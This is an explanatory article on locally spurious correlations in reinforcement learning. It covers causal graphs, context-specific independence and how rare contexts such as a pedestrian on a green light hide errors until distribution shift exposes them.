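# Locally spurious correlations in reinforcement learning

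## Reinforcement learning, causal graphs and spurious correlations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. A program that learns to drive this way will come to rely on the traffic light, which is usually a good guide to when the car has to stop. But the light is a bad guide when a pedestrian is in the road, because the car then has to stop even on green. Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* and call the signal "locally spurious" when a pedestrian is present.

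### States, actions and rewards

The agent is the program that makes the choices, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives the state, which describes the current situation (the car's speed, the colour of the light, whether anyone is in the road), and picks an action, such as braking. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next state.

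The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history provides no further information about the next state.

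The agent's rule for choosing is its policy. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function that assigns, in each state, a probability to each action open to the agent. Learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, write it as

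$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the present return. This is why braking can be the better action even though it earns nothing at the moment: it avoids the large negative reward of a collision a few steps later.

So far, states have had no internal structure. In a factored MDP, a state is a list of variables, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_N)$, and each variable has its own transition probabilities. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which a system administrator looks after four computers in a ring. Each machine is either working or down, and the administrator can reboot one machine per step. A machine's next condition depends on its current condition, the condition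 of its neighbour (the machine before it in the ring), and whether the administrator reboots it. Without a reboot, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.95 if its neighbour is working and 0.475 if its neighbour is down. A machine that is down starts working again with probability 0.0475 if its neighbour is working and 0.0238 if its neighbour is down. A rebooted machine is certain to work at the next step, regardless of its neighbour's condition.

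Four yes-or-no variables make 16 states, so a full table of transition probabilities for the action "do nothing" has 256 entries. The factored description needs four numbers per machine, 16 in all. With thirty machines there are more than a billion states, but the factored description needs only 120 numbers. This saving was the original reason for factoring, and Guestrin and colleagues tested their algorithms on problems with over $10^{40}$ states. Factoring is useful for studying spurious correlations for a different reason: once the state is a list of variables, we can ask which variables matter for which outcomes.

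### Learning a policy or learning a model

An agent does not normally know the transition probabilities or the reward function, so it must learn from experience alone. Many methods learn behaviour directly from that experience, either by adjusting the policy or by estimating the return from each action and picking the action with the highest estimate.

In model-based methods, the agent first learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. To plan, the agent uses the model to predict the returns of several action sequences, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted return. The model can also generate extra training data for a policy.

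A cue is a state variable that a policy or a model uses to choose an action or predict an outcome. A bad cue can corrupt either the choice of action or the prediction behind it. If a policy has learned to brake based only on the colour of the light, the cue leads directly to the wrong action. In a model-based agent, the prediction goes wrong first. Suppose the dynamics model has learned to predict the motion of the car in front from the light. When the light is green, the model predicts that the car will pull away. If the car is waiting for a pedestrian, even a planner that works correctly will accelerate into it.

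### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram of direct influences. For a factored MDP, it has two columns, with the variables of the present state and the action on the left and the variables of the next state on the right. An arrow connects a variable on the left to one on the right if the first directly influences the second. The variables with arrows into a next-state variable $S'_j$ are its parents, written $Pa(j)$. In the ring of computers, the parents of machine 2's next condition are the present conditions of machines 1 and 2 and the administrator's action. The present conditions of machines 3 and 4 have no arrow to it.

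Anyone who knows the values of the parents gains nothing from the other variables, as far as predicting $S'_j$ goes. The transition probabilities therefore break up into small pieces:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_j p(s'_j \mid Pa(j))$$

Hwang and colleagues contrast two kinds of dynamics model. A dense model predicts every variable from the entire state and action, while a causal dynamics model first infers the causal graph and then predicts each variable from its parents only. In the ring, a dense model will use machine 4 to predict machine 2 if the two happen to go up and down together in the training data. A causal model with the right graph cannot do this, because machine 4 is not a parent of machine 2.

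Learning the right graph from data requires assumptions, and Hwang and colleagues list the usual ones. They assume that the agent observes the full state, that no unrecorded variable influences several of the recorded ones at once, and that influences run only from one time step to the next. They also assume faithfulness, which means that if two variables look independent in the data, this is because an arrow is missing and not because two influences cancel exactly. These are strong assumptions. For example, a car on a real street can't observe the full state when it reaches a blind corner.

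The word "influence" also needs care, because observing a variable's value differs from setting it. Causal theory marks the difference with the do-operator. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ among the cases where $X$ is observed to be $x$, while $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of $Y$ when someone intervenes to set $X$ to $x$. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with sailors and scurvy. The ordinary conditional probability of good health given fruit is the probability among sailors who ate fruit. The interventional probability is the probability across the whole crew if everyone is made to eat it. If the officers get most of the fruit and also sleep in the driest cabins, the fruit-eaters will be healthier than fruit alone would make them, so the two probabilities will differ.

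An intervention on a variable deletes every arrow into that variable and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. In the ring of computers, suppose machine 2 is working and machine 1 is equally likely to be up or down. If nobody reboots anything and machine 2 is still working one step later, the probability that machine 1 was up rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because machine 2 is twice as likely to keep working when machine 1 is up (0.95) as when it is down (0.475). If the administrator rebooted machine 2, its working is no evidence about machine 1, and the probability stays at 1/2.

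A reinforcement learning agent intervenes whenever it chooses an action, so it can learn what braking does by braking. However, it does not control most of the state variables this way. The car cannot turn the light green and watch what follows; it only observes green lights together with whatever else tends to be present when lights are green.

### Where spurious correlations come from

A spurious correlation is a statistical association between two variables that does not reflect an effect of one on the other. It usually has one of two sources.

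A common cause is the more familiar source of spurious correlation. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic in the daytime and light traffic at night. The sun and human activity lie behind both brightness and traffic, and neither causes the other. The agent usually cannot observe human activity directly, but it can observe brightness, which predicts traffic density very well. The do-operator distinguishes this correlation from a causal effect. Heavy traffic is common during bright hours, so $P(\text{heavy} \mid \text{bright})$ is high. Floodlights over an empty motorway at night would brighten the road without bringing any cars, so $P(\text{heavy} \mid do(\text{bright}))$ is no higher than the overall rate of heavy traffic.

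*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) uses the older example of a rooster that crows before sunrise. A learner that has always lived near the rooster may come to rely on the crowing to predict sunrise, but the sun still rises if the learner moves out of earshot.

The other, less intuitive source is selection on a common effect, where filtering the data can make two independent variables correlated. Deng and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, in which a user may click on an item because it suits the user's taste or because it is popular. Suppose these two properties are independent, each has probability 1/2, and the user clicks whenever at least one is present. Among the clicked items, any item the user does not like must be popular, while an item the user likes has only a 1/2 chance of being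 popular. Taste and popularity are therefore negatively correlated in a log of clicks, and an agent that learns only from that log sees no other items.

Deng and colleagues argue that an agent can learn spurious correlations even when it gathers its own data. By intervening, the agent learns how its actions affect the reward in the states it meets. But it also has to work out which features of those states matter, and it can only do this by observation. If the items that users click in the training environment always have a certain kind of headline, the agent can end up recommending items because of their headlines.

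### Distribution shift

Relying on a spurious correlation need not do harm while conditions stay the same. Brightness predicts traffic fairly well as long as people keep their usual hours. Problems arise under distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. Situations that follow the training distribution are in-distribution, and those that fall outside it are out-of-distribution. For the car in Ding and colleagues' example, heavy traffic at night after a special event and an empty road at noon are both out-of-distribution.

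The car has driven in darkness and in traffic jams before, but never in both at once. The simulated robot tasks on Ding and colleagues' project page isolate this kind of novelty. In one task, the robot has to lift a block. During training, a red block is always on the right and a green block always on the left, and the shifted test swaps the sides. Both colours and both positions are familiar, and the physics of lifting has not changed. Yet the policy from a standard algorithm failed in their out-of-distribution test, while one they had trained for robustness to such shifts could still succeed.

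The agent can also cause distribution shift. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset may, once it starts acting, reach combinations of state and action that the dataset never contained. An agent that improves during training stops encountering the situations it learned from. In the traffic simulation of *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators* (2022), for example, a green light predicts that a new car will arrive three steps later, but only while traffic is dense. The correlation disappears once the policies improve, because traffic is then no longer dense.

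A causal graph should help with spurious correlations because the independences that follow from the environment's dynamics hold under any distribution of states, even when the policy changes. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) gives this as the reason to want a graph that captures as many of these independences as possible. If the graph has no arrow from brightness to traffic density, a causal dynamics model will ignore brightness when predicting traffic density, both by day and by night.

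This protection covers only influences that are absent in every state, because a single graph for the entire environment must include an arrow if the influence exists in any state. Machine 1 affects machine 2 on most steps, so the arrow between them stays, and a causal dynamics model still takes machine 1 as an input on the step when a reboot has made it irrelevant. Likewise, the traffic light is a real reason for the car to stop or go, so any correct graph of driving must include it, but the graph does not show that a pedestrian in the road makes a green light irrelevant. Independence that holds in one part of the state-action space and fails elsewhere is called local independence.

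## What makes a correlation locally spurious

Researchers working on probabilistic graphs had a way to express local independence by 1996, and the current definitions in reinforcement learning derive from it.

### Independence in a single context

Ordinary conditional independence is a claim about all values at once. Variables $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ if

$$P(X \mid Z, Y) = P(X \mid Z)$$

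for every combination of values that can occur. Anyone who knows $Z$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $Y$. A missing arrow in a causal graph stands for a claim of this kind.

Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper that first appeared in 1996, define a weaker relation. $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ in the context $c$ if

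$$P(X \mid Z, c, Y) = P(X \mid Z, c) \quad \text{whenever } P(Y, Z, c) > 0$$

Here $c$ is one setting of some further variables, such as "the administrator reboots machine 2" in the ring of computers. The equation has to hold for that setting but may fail for all others.

We can check such a claim in a table of probabilities. Machine 2's next condition has three yes-or-no parents, so its table has eight rows. The four rows with a reboot all give the same probability that machine 2 works, and the other four give four different ones. So machine 1 matters only when there is no reboot, and the table needs only five distinct numbers instead of eight. Boutilier and colleagues use an example with the same structure. They call an arrow "vacuous" in a context if it makes no difference there, and they delete the vacuous arrows to get a smaller graph. They also prove that any further independence we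 read off the smaller graph is genuine.

*Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) traces contextual independence to 1993 work on influence diagrams. Its definition allows the context to be empty, meaning that no variable has a fixed value, and in that case it reduces to ordinary conditional independence. Most statistical tests of dependence address only this global version. *Structural Conditional Independence Test via Neural Quantile Resolution* (2026) notes that dependence in large observational datasets often occurs in particular subpopulations or contexts, and that a single yes-or-no result may not explain why a variable matters.

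### From single values to regions

Defining a context by exact values works for a discrete event such as a reboot, but not for a continuous quantity such as distance. A driving log may contain thousands of moments with a pedestrian less than 20 metres away and none with a pedestrian at exactly 12.37 metres. Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) therefore extend the idea to continuous variables in *On Discovery of Local Independence over Continuous Variables via Neural Contextual Decomposition*, and call the result context-set specific independence.

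The context is now a set $\mathcal{E}$ of situations that has positive probability. Split the parents of an outcome $Y$ into a group $A$, with values $x_A$, and the remaining parents, with values $x_{A^c}$. The remaining parents are irrelevant on $\mathcal{E}$ if

$$p(y \mid x_{A^c}, x_A) = p(y \mid x'_{A^c}, x_A)$$

for every two situations in $\mathcal{E}$ that agree on $x_A$. In words: as long as we stay inside the set, changing the remaining parents does not change the distribution of the outcome. A medical example shows why the context should be a region. Smoking generally affects blood pressure, but according to a 1985 study that Hwang and colleagues cite in their 2024 paper, it has no effect on people whose ratio of alpha to beta lipoproteins exceeds a certain threshold.

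The 2024 paper carries the definition over to factored MDPs. A situation is now a pair of state and action, and the outcome is a next-state variable $S'_j$. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a context and $T$ some of the parents of $S'_j$. Local independence holds if

$$p(s'_j \mid x_{T^c}, x_T) = p(s'_j \mid x'_{T^c}, x_T)$$

for every two state-action pairs in $\mathcal{D}$ that agree on $T$. The smallest $T$ for which this is true is the set of local parents, written $Pa(j; \mathcal{D})$. The local causal graph $\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{D}}$ has the same variables as the global graph, but it has an arrow into $S'_j$ only from the local parents.

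The arrows in a local graph are a subset of those in the global graph, because an influence that exists nowhere in the state-action space cannot exist in a part of it. If the context is the whole space, the two graphs are the same.

The number of arrows that a local graph drops from the global graph varies widely. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) argues that global graphs are seldom sparse enough to be of much use, and quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark that "there are (almost) no true zeros". In one of its examples, a robot has two arms that can interfere with each other, so the global graph has to connect them. While the arms are far apart, the local graph splits into two unconnected halves, and a model can treat each arm separately. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) states that the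 local graph is enough to work out the effect of an intervention if the situations before and after the change both lie in the context. Moving the left arm next to the right one leaves that context, so the local graph no longer applies.

### The light and the pedestrian

Hwang and colleagues define local independence and the local causal graph formally, but they use the phrase "locally spurious" only informally. Besides the traffic light, they discuss a simulated robot task in which a box attracts a ball if both are magnetic and otherwise has no effect on it. They call the box locally spurious when either object is not magnetic. In this usage, a locally spurious variable is roughly one in $Pa(j)$ but not in $Pa(j; \mathcal{D})$. This is a reasonable start, but it leaves out the correlation.

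The driving example fits in four cells, which give the right action for each combination of light and pedestrian.

| | No pedestrian in the road | Pedestrian in the road |
|---|---|---|
| Green light | go | stop |
| Red light | stop | stop |

With no pedestrian, the light settles what to do. With a pedestrian in the road, the right action is the same under both colours, so the light is irrelevant. (The reverse is also true: when the light is red, it makes no difference whether there is a pedestrian.)

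The irrelevance can be hard to see if we store the table in an inconvenient form. Boutilier and colleagues store such tables as trees of questions. If the first question is about the pedestrian, "yes" leads straight to "stop" without a question about the light, so the tree's structure shows that the light is irrelevant. If the first question is about the light, every path includes the light, even the paths with a pedestrian. The answers are still correct, but we have to compare the ends of the branches to find that the light makes no difference when there is a pedestrian. Boutilier and colleagues give a similar example in which their test of the tree's structure misses a true independence, though the test never reports a false one.

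Suppose the light is green half the time and a pedestrian is in the road 2% of the time, whatever the light shows. A car that looks only at the light then acts correctly in 99% of situations. All its errors occur when the light is green and a pedestrian is in the road (the top right cell). When a pedestrian is in the road, the light doesn't correlate with the right action, because the right action is always to stop. The correlation comes from situations where the road is clear, and the car errs by also relying on it when a pedestrian is there.

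We can now make the phrase precise. Take a cue $C$, an outcome $Y$ and a context $\mathcal{D}$. The cue is locally spurious for the outcome in that context if it helps to predict the outcome over all situations taken together, but for some value $c$ that occurs in the context,

$$\arg\max_y P(y \mid c) \neq \arg\max_y P(y \mid c, \mathcal{D})$$

The left side of the inequality is the best guess from the cue alone, and the right side is the best guess from the cue and the context. When the light is green, the probability that the car should stop is 0.02, so the best guess from the light alone is "go". When the light is green and a pedestrian is in the road, the probability is 1, so the best guess is "stop". The inequality doesn't hold for a red light, because the car should stop whether or not there is a pedestrian.

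### From the next state to the right action

The driving example does not match the formal definition of local independence, which concerns the next state rather than the right action. The light affects whether the car should brake, but the brakes work equally well on red and on green, so the light has no direct effect on where the car will be one step later.

Treating the reward as one more outcome and finding its local parents doesn't quite solve the problem, because the reward can depend on a variable that doesn't affect which action is best. Suppose the penalty is 100 for hitting a pedestrian, 10 for running a red light and 1 for waiting. With a pedestrian in the road, the penalty for driving on is 100 on green and 110 on red, so the reward still depends on the light, even though waiting is far better under both colours.

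The outcome has to be the best action itself. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible afterwards, and let $a^*(s)$ be the action with the highest such value, assuming there is only one. The context is now a set of states, because the action is what the agent has to choose. The variables outside $T$ are locally irrelevant to the decision if

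$$a^*(x_{T^c}, x_T) = a^*(x'_{T^c}, x_T)$$

for every two states in the context that agree on $T$. This is a weaker demand than equal returns, and the pedestrian case meets it. The next-state version remains the right one for a dynamics model, whose job is to predict. A policy needs the version with actions.

### Irrelevant causes, proxies and hidden causes

The traffic light is a real cause of the right action, because changing the light when no pedestrian is in the road changes the right action. When a pedestrian is in the road, the light is a locally irrelevant cause, meaning that it affects the right action in some contexts but not in this one.

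There may also be a lead car, far enough ahead that there is no risk of hitting it. The lead car usually obeys the light, so its brake lights are a good guide to whether the light is red. But nothing the lead car does changes what the car behind should do. The lead car's brake lights are a local proxy, a variable that never affects the outcome but tracks it in some contexts. They mislead when, for example, the lead car crosses the stop line just before the light turns red, because it then drives on while the car behind should stop.

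The two cases need different remedies. A designer can remove the lead car from the agent's inputs and lose nothing, as long as the agent can see the light and the road. If the designer removed the light, the car would run red lights. A correct global causal graph has no arrow from the lead car to the outcome, but it has to keep the arrow from the light. Local graphs are therefore needed mainly for locally irrelevant causes, such as the light.

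Both cues also differ from a correlation with a hidden common cause. The lead car and the right action have a common cause, the light, but the agent can see it. Once the agent knows the light and the pedestrian, the lead car gives it no further information about the right action. Brightness and traffic density both depend on human activity, which the agent does not observe, so brightness can still help predict traffic when the agent knows everything else in its state. Such a correlation also need not be local, since it may hold equally throughout the training data. Hwang and colleagues exclude correlations with hidden common causes by assumption.

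| Cue and outcome | Does setting the cue change the outcome anywhere? | Does it do so in this context? | Does the cue still help to predict the outcome when the agent knows the other observed variables? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and right action, pedestrian in the road | Yes | No | No |
| Lead car and right action, lead car already over the line | No | No | No |
| Brightness and traffic density | No | No | Yes |

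### Logic, friction, a closed door and arm pain

A definition should also cover cases less tidy than the pedestrian one. Hwang and colleagues give several examples of local independence. The simplest is a logical rule in which $Y$ is true if $A$, $B$ or $C$ is true. When $A$ is true, $B$ and $C$ have no effect on $Y$. This is the four-cell table with one more variable.

Whether $B$ also misleads depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent and each is true 10% of the time. When $B$ is false, $Y$ is true in only 19% of cases, so the best guess from $B$ alone is that $Y$ is false. This guess is wrong if $A$ is true. If each variable is instead true half the time, $Y$ is true in 75% of cases when $B$ is false, so the best guess is already that $Y$ is true, and learning that $A$ is true does not change it. $B$ is equally irrelevant in both examples,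 because irrelevance depends only on the rule, but it is locally spurious only in the first.

Static friction is a harder test of these definitions. A box at rest moves only if a push exceeds the frictional resistance, so below that threshold the strength of the push is irrelevant to the box's next position. The context here is a range of push strengths, and the irrelevant variable is push strength itself. The definition with sets can express this, but the 1996 definition cannot, because it requires the variables that fix the context to be different from the ones it declares independent.

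Extending a correlation beyond the range where it holds can produce strange predictions. Suppose a box moves only when the push exceeds a threshold of 10 newtons, and pushes of 12 and 16 newtons move it 2 and 6 centimetres. A straight line through these two points predicts that a push of 4 newtons will move the box 6 centimetres backwards, even though the strength of the push does cause movement above the threshold.

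In the closed-door example, any object in the house can affect what happens next to a home robot while the door is open, but only objects in the same room can while it is closed. Hwang and colleagues contrast this with dividing situations by whether the lights are on, which is a valid division but not a useful one here because every object stays relevant whether the lights are on or off.

When the door between the hall and the kitchen is closed, objects in the kitchen are irrelevant to a robot in the hall. They mislead the robot only if its model has also learned a correlation that fails when the door is closed. For example, if a ball rolling around the kitchen often reaches the hall and bumps into the robot, the model may learn to predict a bump whenever the ball heads for the doorway. This prediction is wrong when the door is closed.

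*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a medical system that assigns urgent care and has learned to rely on the correlation between arm pain and heart attacks. The system recommends emergency care for a patient with a minor arm injury. A heart attack needs urgent care with or without arm pain, so the system should ignore arm pain in that context. For a patient with an arm injury, however, arm pain is important in choosing the treatment.

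Suppose the system learned mostly from patients with heart attacks and patients with nothing much wrong. Arm pain is then a good sign of urgency, but the system may fail to treat a heart attack without arm pain as urgent. That error is like the pedestrian case, since the cue is irrelevant in the context where it misleads. The error that Gajcin and Dusparic describe occurs in the other context, where arm pain does bear on the treatment but the system associates it with the wrong treatment.

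A cue can mislead even without local independence, if it is relevant in two contexts but calls for a different action in each. The definition based on best guesses covers this case, because most patients with arm pain in the training data need urgent care, while most patients with arm pain and a minor injury do not. A definition based only on missing arrows would miss it, because the local graph for arm injuries includes an arrow from arm pain to the right treatment.

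In the arm-pain example, no single list of inputs is right for all patients. Gajcin and Dusparic use the example to criticise earlier work on causal confusion in imitation learning, which assumed that the same variables are the true causes in every state. Under that assumption, finding one correct list of inputs would be enough.

### Objections to the definition

One could argue that no correlation is spurious once the agent observes the full state, since all four cells of the driving table are correct. On this view, if a car observes both the light and the pedestrian and still drives on, the error comes from the learner's failure to learn the table rather than from the correlation.

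Much of this objection is right. A learner that takes the whole state into account, and has seen every combination of state variables often enough, will not go wrong by relying on the light. "Locally spurious" always involves a predictor that uses a cue without regard to context. But a pedestrian makes the light irrelevant whatever the learner does, and how rarely pedestrians step out on green is a property of the data. No realistic learner has seen every combination, either. Twenty yes-or-no variables give over a million combinations, and most of them will be missing from any training log. The learner has to generalise from the combinations it has seen, and a cue that worked there is the natural thing to generalise from. The objection also assumes that the agent sees the full state. If a parked van hides the pedestrian, even a perfect learner lacks the information it needs.

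The definition may also be too easy to satisfy. In a context containing only one state and action, every variable is constant, so nothing can depend on any of them. Every cue is therefore locally irrelevant in some context. Hwang and colleagues prove more generally that shrinking a context can remove arrows from its local graph but never add them.

*Quantized Local Independence Discovery for Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, the 2023 workshop version of the work by Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, describes a tradeoff in choosing contexts. A narrower context may have a sparser graph but is less likely to occur, so the contexts worth finding are common and have sparse graphs. The learning algorithm therefore uses a limited number of contexts and favours those that keep the average number of arrows small, weighted by how often each context occurs.

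For a single cue, a simpler safeguard is to require that the cue still varies within the context. When a pedestrian is in the road, the light may be red or green, but the right action is the same, so the light is irrelevant to the action in that context. The requirement excludes the context "green light and pedestrian in the road", where the light is irrelevant only because it cannot change.

Continuous variables are less prone to this problem. Above the friction threshold, pushes of 12 and 12.1 newtons move the box by different distances, and distance still depends on force however much we narrow the range, unless we narrow it to a single value. Hwang and colleagues use this kind of stability to define a "canonical" context as one whose local graph is shared by every smaller context inside it. Taken literally, the definition doesn't suit yes-or-no variables. A single cell can have positive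 probability and always has an empty graph, so only a context with no arrows could be canonical.

The most serious difficulty is that a context may have more than one local graph. In a town where pedestrians cross exactly when the cars have a red light, only two cells of the table occur: green with no pedestrian, where the car should go, and red with a pedestrian, where it should stop. Either the light or the presence of a pedestrian is enough to determine the right action, so either could be the smallest sufficient set. This context therefore has two local graphs with one arrow each, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

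Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a local graph always exists but may not be unique. They therefore assume a local form of faithfulness, under which a context contains no independences beyond those that its local graph implies. The town violates this assumption. A graph with an arrow only from the light implies that the pedestrian is irrelevant once we know the light, but it does not imply that the light is irrelevant once we know about the pedestrian, which is also true in the town.

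The assumption is stronger than it looks, because Hwang and colleagues state it for every context. Even the four-cell table fails to meet it, since the two cells from the town form a context in any place where all four cells occur. The assumption is more plausible if it covers only the contexts that a method ends up using. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025), which deals with causal graphs that change with unrecorded contexts, also relies on faithfulness for its claim that the discovered graphs will be consistent.

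More data from the same town would not show which graph is right. A car that responds only to the light and a car that responds only to pedestrians will behave identically there until somebody crosses on green or the light turns red when nobody is crossing.

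## Why training hides the error and distribution shift exposes it

The usual explanation of how an agent can rely on a locally spurious cue all through training, and fail only later, has five steps:

1. The combination of cue and context that misleads, such as a green light with a pedestrian in the road, is rare in training.
2. A simpler rule that ignores the context therefore fits the training data almost as well as the correct rule.
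3. The simpler rule costs the agent very little return in training, so the learner has little reason to give it up.
4. In use, the misleading combination becomes common.
5. The agent's performance therefore falls.

Any of the premises can fail. Some agents also fail when the context was common in training, which this argument does not explain.

### Ten frames in ten thousand

In an invented driving log of 10,000 frames, half show a red light and half show a green one. Pedestrians mostly cross while the cars have a red light, so they appear in 1,000 red frames but in only 10 green ones.

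| | No pedestrian in the road | Pedestrian in the road |
|---|---|---|
| Green light | 4,990 frames | 10 frames |
| Red light | 4,000 frames | 1,000 frames |

A rule that uses only the light is right in 99.9% of frames but wrong in all 10 green frames with a pedestrian. A rule that uses only the pedestrian is far less accurate, because the car would drive through 4,000 red lights on an empty road. Adding the pedestrian to the light-only rule improves accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

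Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. A random sample of 1,000 test frames from the same streets has a 37% chance of including no pedestrian on green. Testing only on frames with pedestrians hardly helps, since 1,000 of those 1,010 frames have a red light and the rule still scores 99%. The failure is obvious only if we test solely on frames with a pedestrian and a green light, where the rule scores zero.

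Now suppose pedestrians start appearing in 10% of green frames. Half of all frames are green, so the same rule is wrong in 5% of frames, fifty times as often as before.

The general form is a weighted average. Divide all situations into contexts $z$, and let $L_z$ be a rule's average error within context $z$. If $p(z)$ is the share of each context in training and $q(z)$ its share in use, then

$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_z p(z)\,L_z \qquad L_{\text{use}} = \sum_z q(z)\,L_z$$

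Each cell of the table is a context. The rule that uses only the light has an error of 1 in the top right cell and 0 in the others, so its overall error equals that cell's share, which is 0.001 in training and 0.05 in use. The training objective that Hwang and colleagues analyse also weights a wrong prediction in a context in proportion to how often that context occurs in the training data.

$q$ may equal $p$. If pedestrians cross on green as rarely in use as in training, the car keeps its 99.9% accuracy, but it still fails to stop for a pedestrian once every thousand frames on average. The shares can change because the designer moves the car to another city or because the agent's trajectories change.

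### When a rare error is expensive

A rare error can greatly reduce return even if it barely affects accuracy. In the earlier driving example, the penalty is 100 for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for waiting. Over the whole log, the correct rule waits in 5,010 frames, for a total penalty of 5,010. The rule based only on the light waits in 5,000 frames and hits a pedestrian in 10, for a total of 6,000. That is about 20% worse, which should be noticeable during training. If the penalty for hitting a pedestrian were 5, this rule's total would be 5,050, less than 1% worse.

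So rarity hides the error only if the error's frequency multiplied by its penalty is also small. A designer can therefore make the penalty large, but this remedy has limits. Most learners update on small random batches of data. With batches of 256, the size Hwang and colleagues use, about 77% of batches from this log would contain no green frame with a pedestrian, so the signal would be large but intermittent. A large penalty also does not help a dynamics model that learns by minimising its average prediction error, because that average gives a frame that ends in a collision the same weight as any other frame.

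### The preference for simple rules

A learner that minimised its training error exactly would learn the whole table, even if this improved accuracy by only 0.1 points. The argument therefore depends on the learner stopping short of that minimum. The usual explanation for why it would is simplicity bias, a tendency to prefer the simpler of two functions that fit the data about equally well.

Some designers build in this preference by penalising the model for each variable it uses. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao et al., 2022) reports that such a penalty was hard to set in earlier work by some of the same researchers. A large penalty often made predictions of rare events less accurate, while a small one failed to suppress spurious correlations tied to frequent events.

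Suppose a learner trained on the driving log predicts the probability that the car should stop, and its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. With no inputs, the best achievable loss is 0.693. The light alone brings it down to 0.0072, which is 99% of the possible improvement. Adding the pedestrian removes the remaining 0.0072. If the score includes a penalty of 0.001 for each input, the weight that Hwang and colleagues put on each arrow in their experiments, including the pedestrian improves the score. But if only one frame in 10,000 showed a pedestrian on green, the gain would be 0.00095, which is less than the penalty, so the learner would score better by ignoring pedestrians.

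An ordinary neural network has no such penalty, but the order in which training reduces the error could still bias it. At the start, almost every frame in the log pushes the network towards using the light. Once the network uses it, only ten frames still produce a large error, and training may end before they have much effect.

This mechanism is plausible but need not hold in every case, and there is evidence that networks can learn more than surface correlations. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a 2022 experiment in which a language model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had an internal representation of the board. When the experimenters altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards outside the training distribution.

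The Othello result is a weaker counterexample to simplicity bias than it looks, because the legal moves depend on the board at every turn. A model that ignored the board would make errors constantly, whereas one that ignored pedestrians would make an error in only one frame in a thousand. The case for simplicity bias is strongest when the extra variable matters this rarely.

### More frequent contexts and unfamiliar values

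The move to 10% pedestrians on green changes how often each context occurs, which we can call a frequency shift. It changes $q(z)$ in the weighted average but leaves every $L_z$ the same. A frequency shift does not harm a car that has learned all four cells of the table.

In a value shift, by contrast, an irrelevant variable takes values within the context that it did not take in training, which changes $L_z$ itself. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road and the traffic light is flashing amber, which the car has never seen. The right action is still to stop, but the car's policy takes the light as an input, and its training did not determine how the policy responds to flashing amber.

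Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example of a robot, two doors and a clock on the wall. When door B is at an angle that never occurred in training, or the clock shows a new time, a dense model's prediction for door A can go wrong, although neither affects door A. In some of their more complex simulations, the accuracy of dense models fell by 60 to 90% on unseen states, while a model that learned to drop the unnecessary inputs stayed about as accurate as before.

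The training data contains plenty of evidence that the clock is irrelevant, but only for the clock times it covers. Training makes a flexible model's dependence on the clock small over that range. The dependence can still be large outside it.

The robot task with the magnetic ball and box shows how this works when the variable is irrelevant only locally. The robot has to reach the ball. Its model needs the box's position as an input, but has to cancel the box's influence whenever one of the objects is not magnetic. Suppose the cancellation leaves an error of 0.01 times the box's position (an invented figure). The table is 0.9 wide, so with positions measured from its centre, the error in training is at most 0.0045, well within the distance of 0.05 that counts as reaching the ball. If the input for the box's position is 100, the error is 1, which is more than the width of the table.

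Hwang and colleagues ran a similar test. They made one object non-magnetic and drew the box's position from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, so the box was almost never on the table. The average return of an ordinary dense network fell from 8.4 in training to 0.9 in this test.

In their other environment, ten nodes each have one of five colours, and recolouring one node also changes the nodes it influences. When the first node is red, many of these influences switch off. In testing, Hwang and colleagues set the first node to red and corrupted the recorded colours of two, four or six other nodes, which no longer mattered for predicting the rest. In one version of this task, eight of the nine methods they compared had returns between 18.5 and 19.7 in training. With two corrupted nodes, their returns ranged from about 6 to about 15, so training return was almost useless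 for predicting which methods would perform well in the test.

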